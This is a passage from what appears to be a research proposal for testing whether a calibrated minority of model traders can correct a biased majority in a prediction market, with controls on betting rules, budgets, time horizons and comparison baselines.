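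The researcher could create the biased majority by training copies of a model on records in which 70% of similar events happened, when the real rate is 50%. Before trading, the researcher would collect these copies' forecasts privately to confirm that their stated forecasts were sincere. The researcher would train the minority copies on accurate records and check their calibration on a separate set of questions. In a second version, the minority would also have information about particular events, because recalibration can't supply that.

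Experiments should also vary traders' budgets and how they bet. If some markets used a fixed betting rule and others let the models choose their stakes, comparing them would show whether a failure came from poor forecasts or poor betting. Maresca's results suggest varying the time until the event too. Traders put 75% of their wealth into the market when the event was four days away but only 17% when it was two years away, so even a well-funded minority might not use its money on distant events.

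Researchers should also run each market without the calibrated minority, a comparison nobody could make in Iowa. A two-sided version, with half of the biased copies trained to forecast too low, would show how much harder one-sided bias is to correct.

The market would then have to beat an average of the same private forecasts, recalibrated on the same past outcomes. Douven's learned combinations would be another useful comparison. A market of Kelly bettors with equal money would need about a hundred questions to catch up with recalibration, so the test should run for well over that number. Some markets should hide past outcomes from the traders, because a biased majority that sees them might correct itself without the minority's help.
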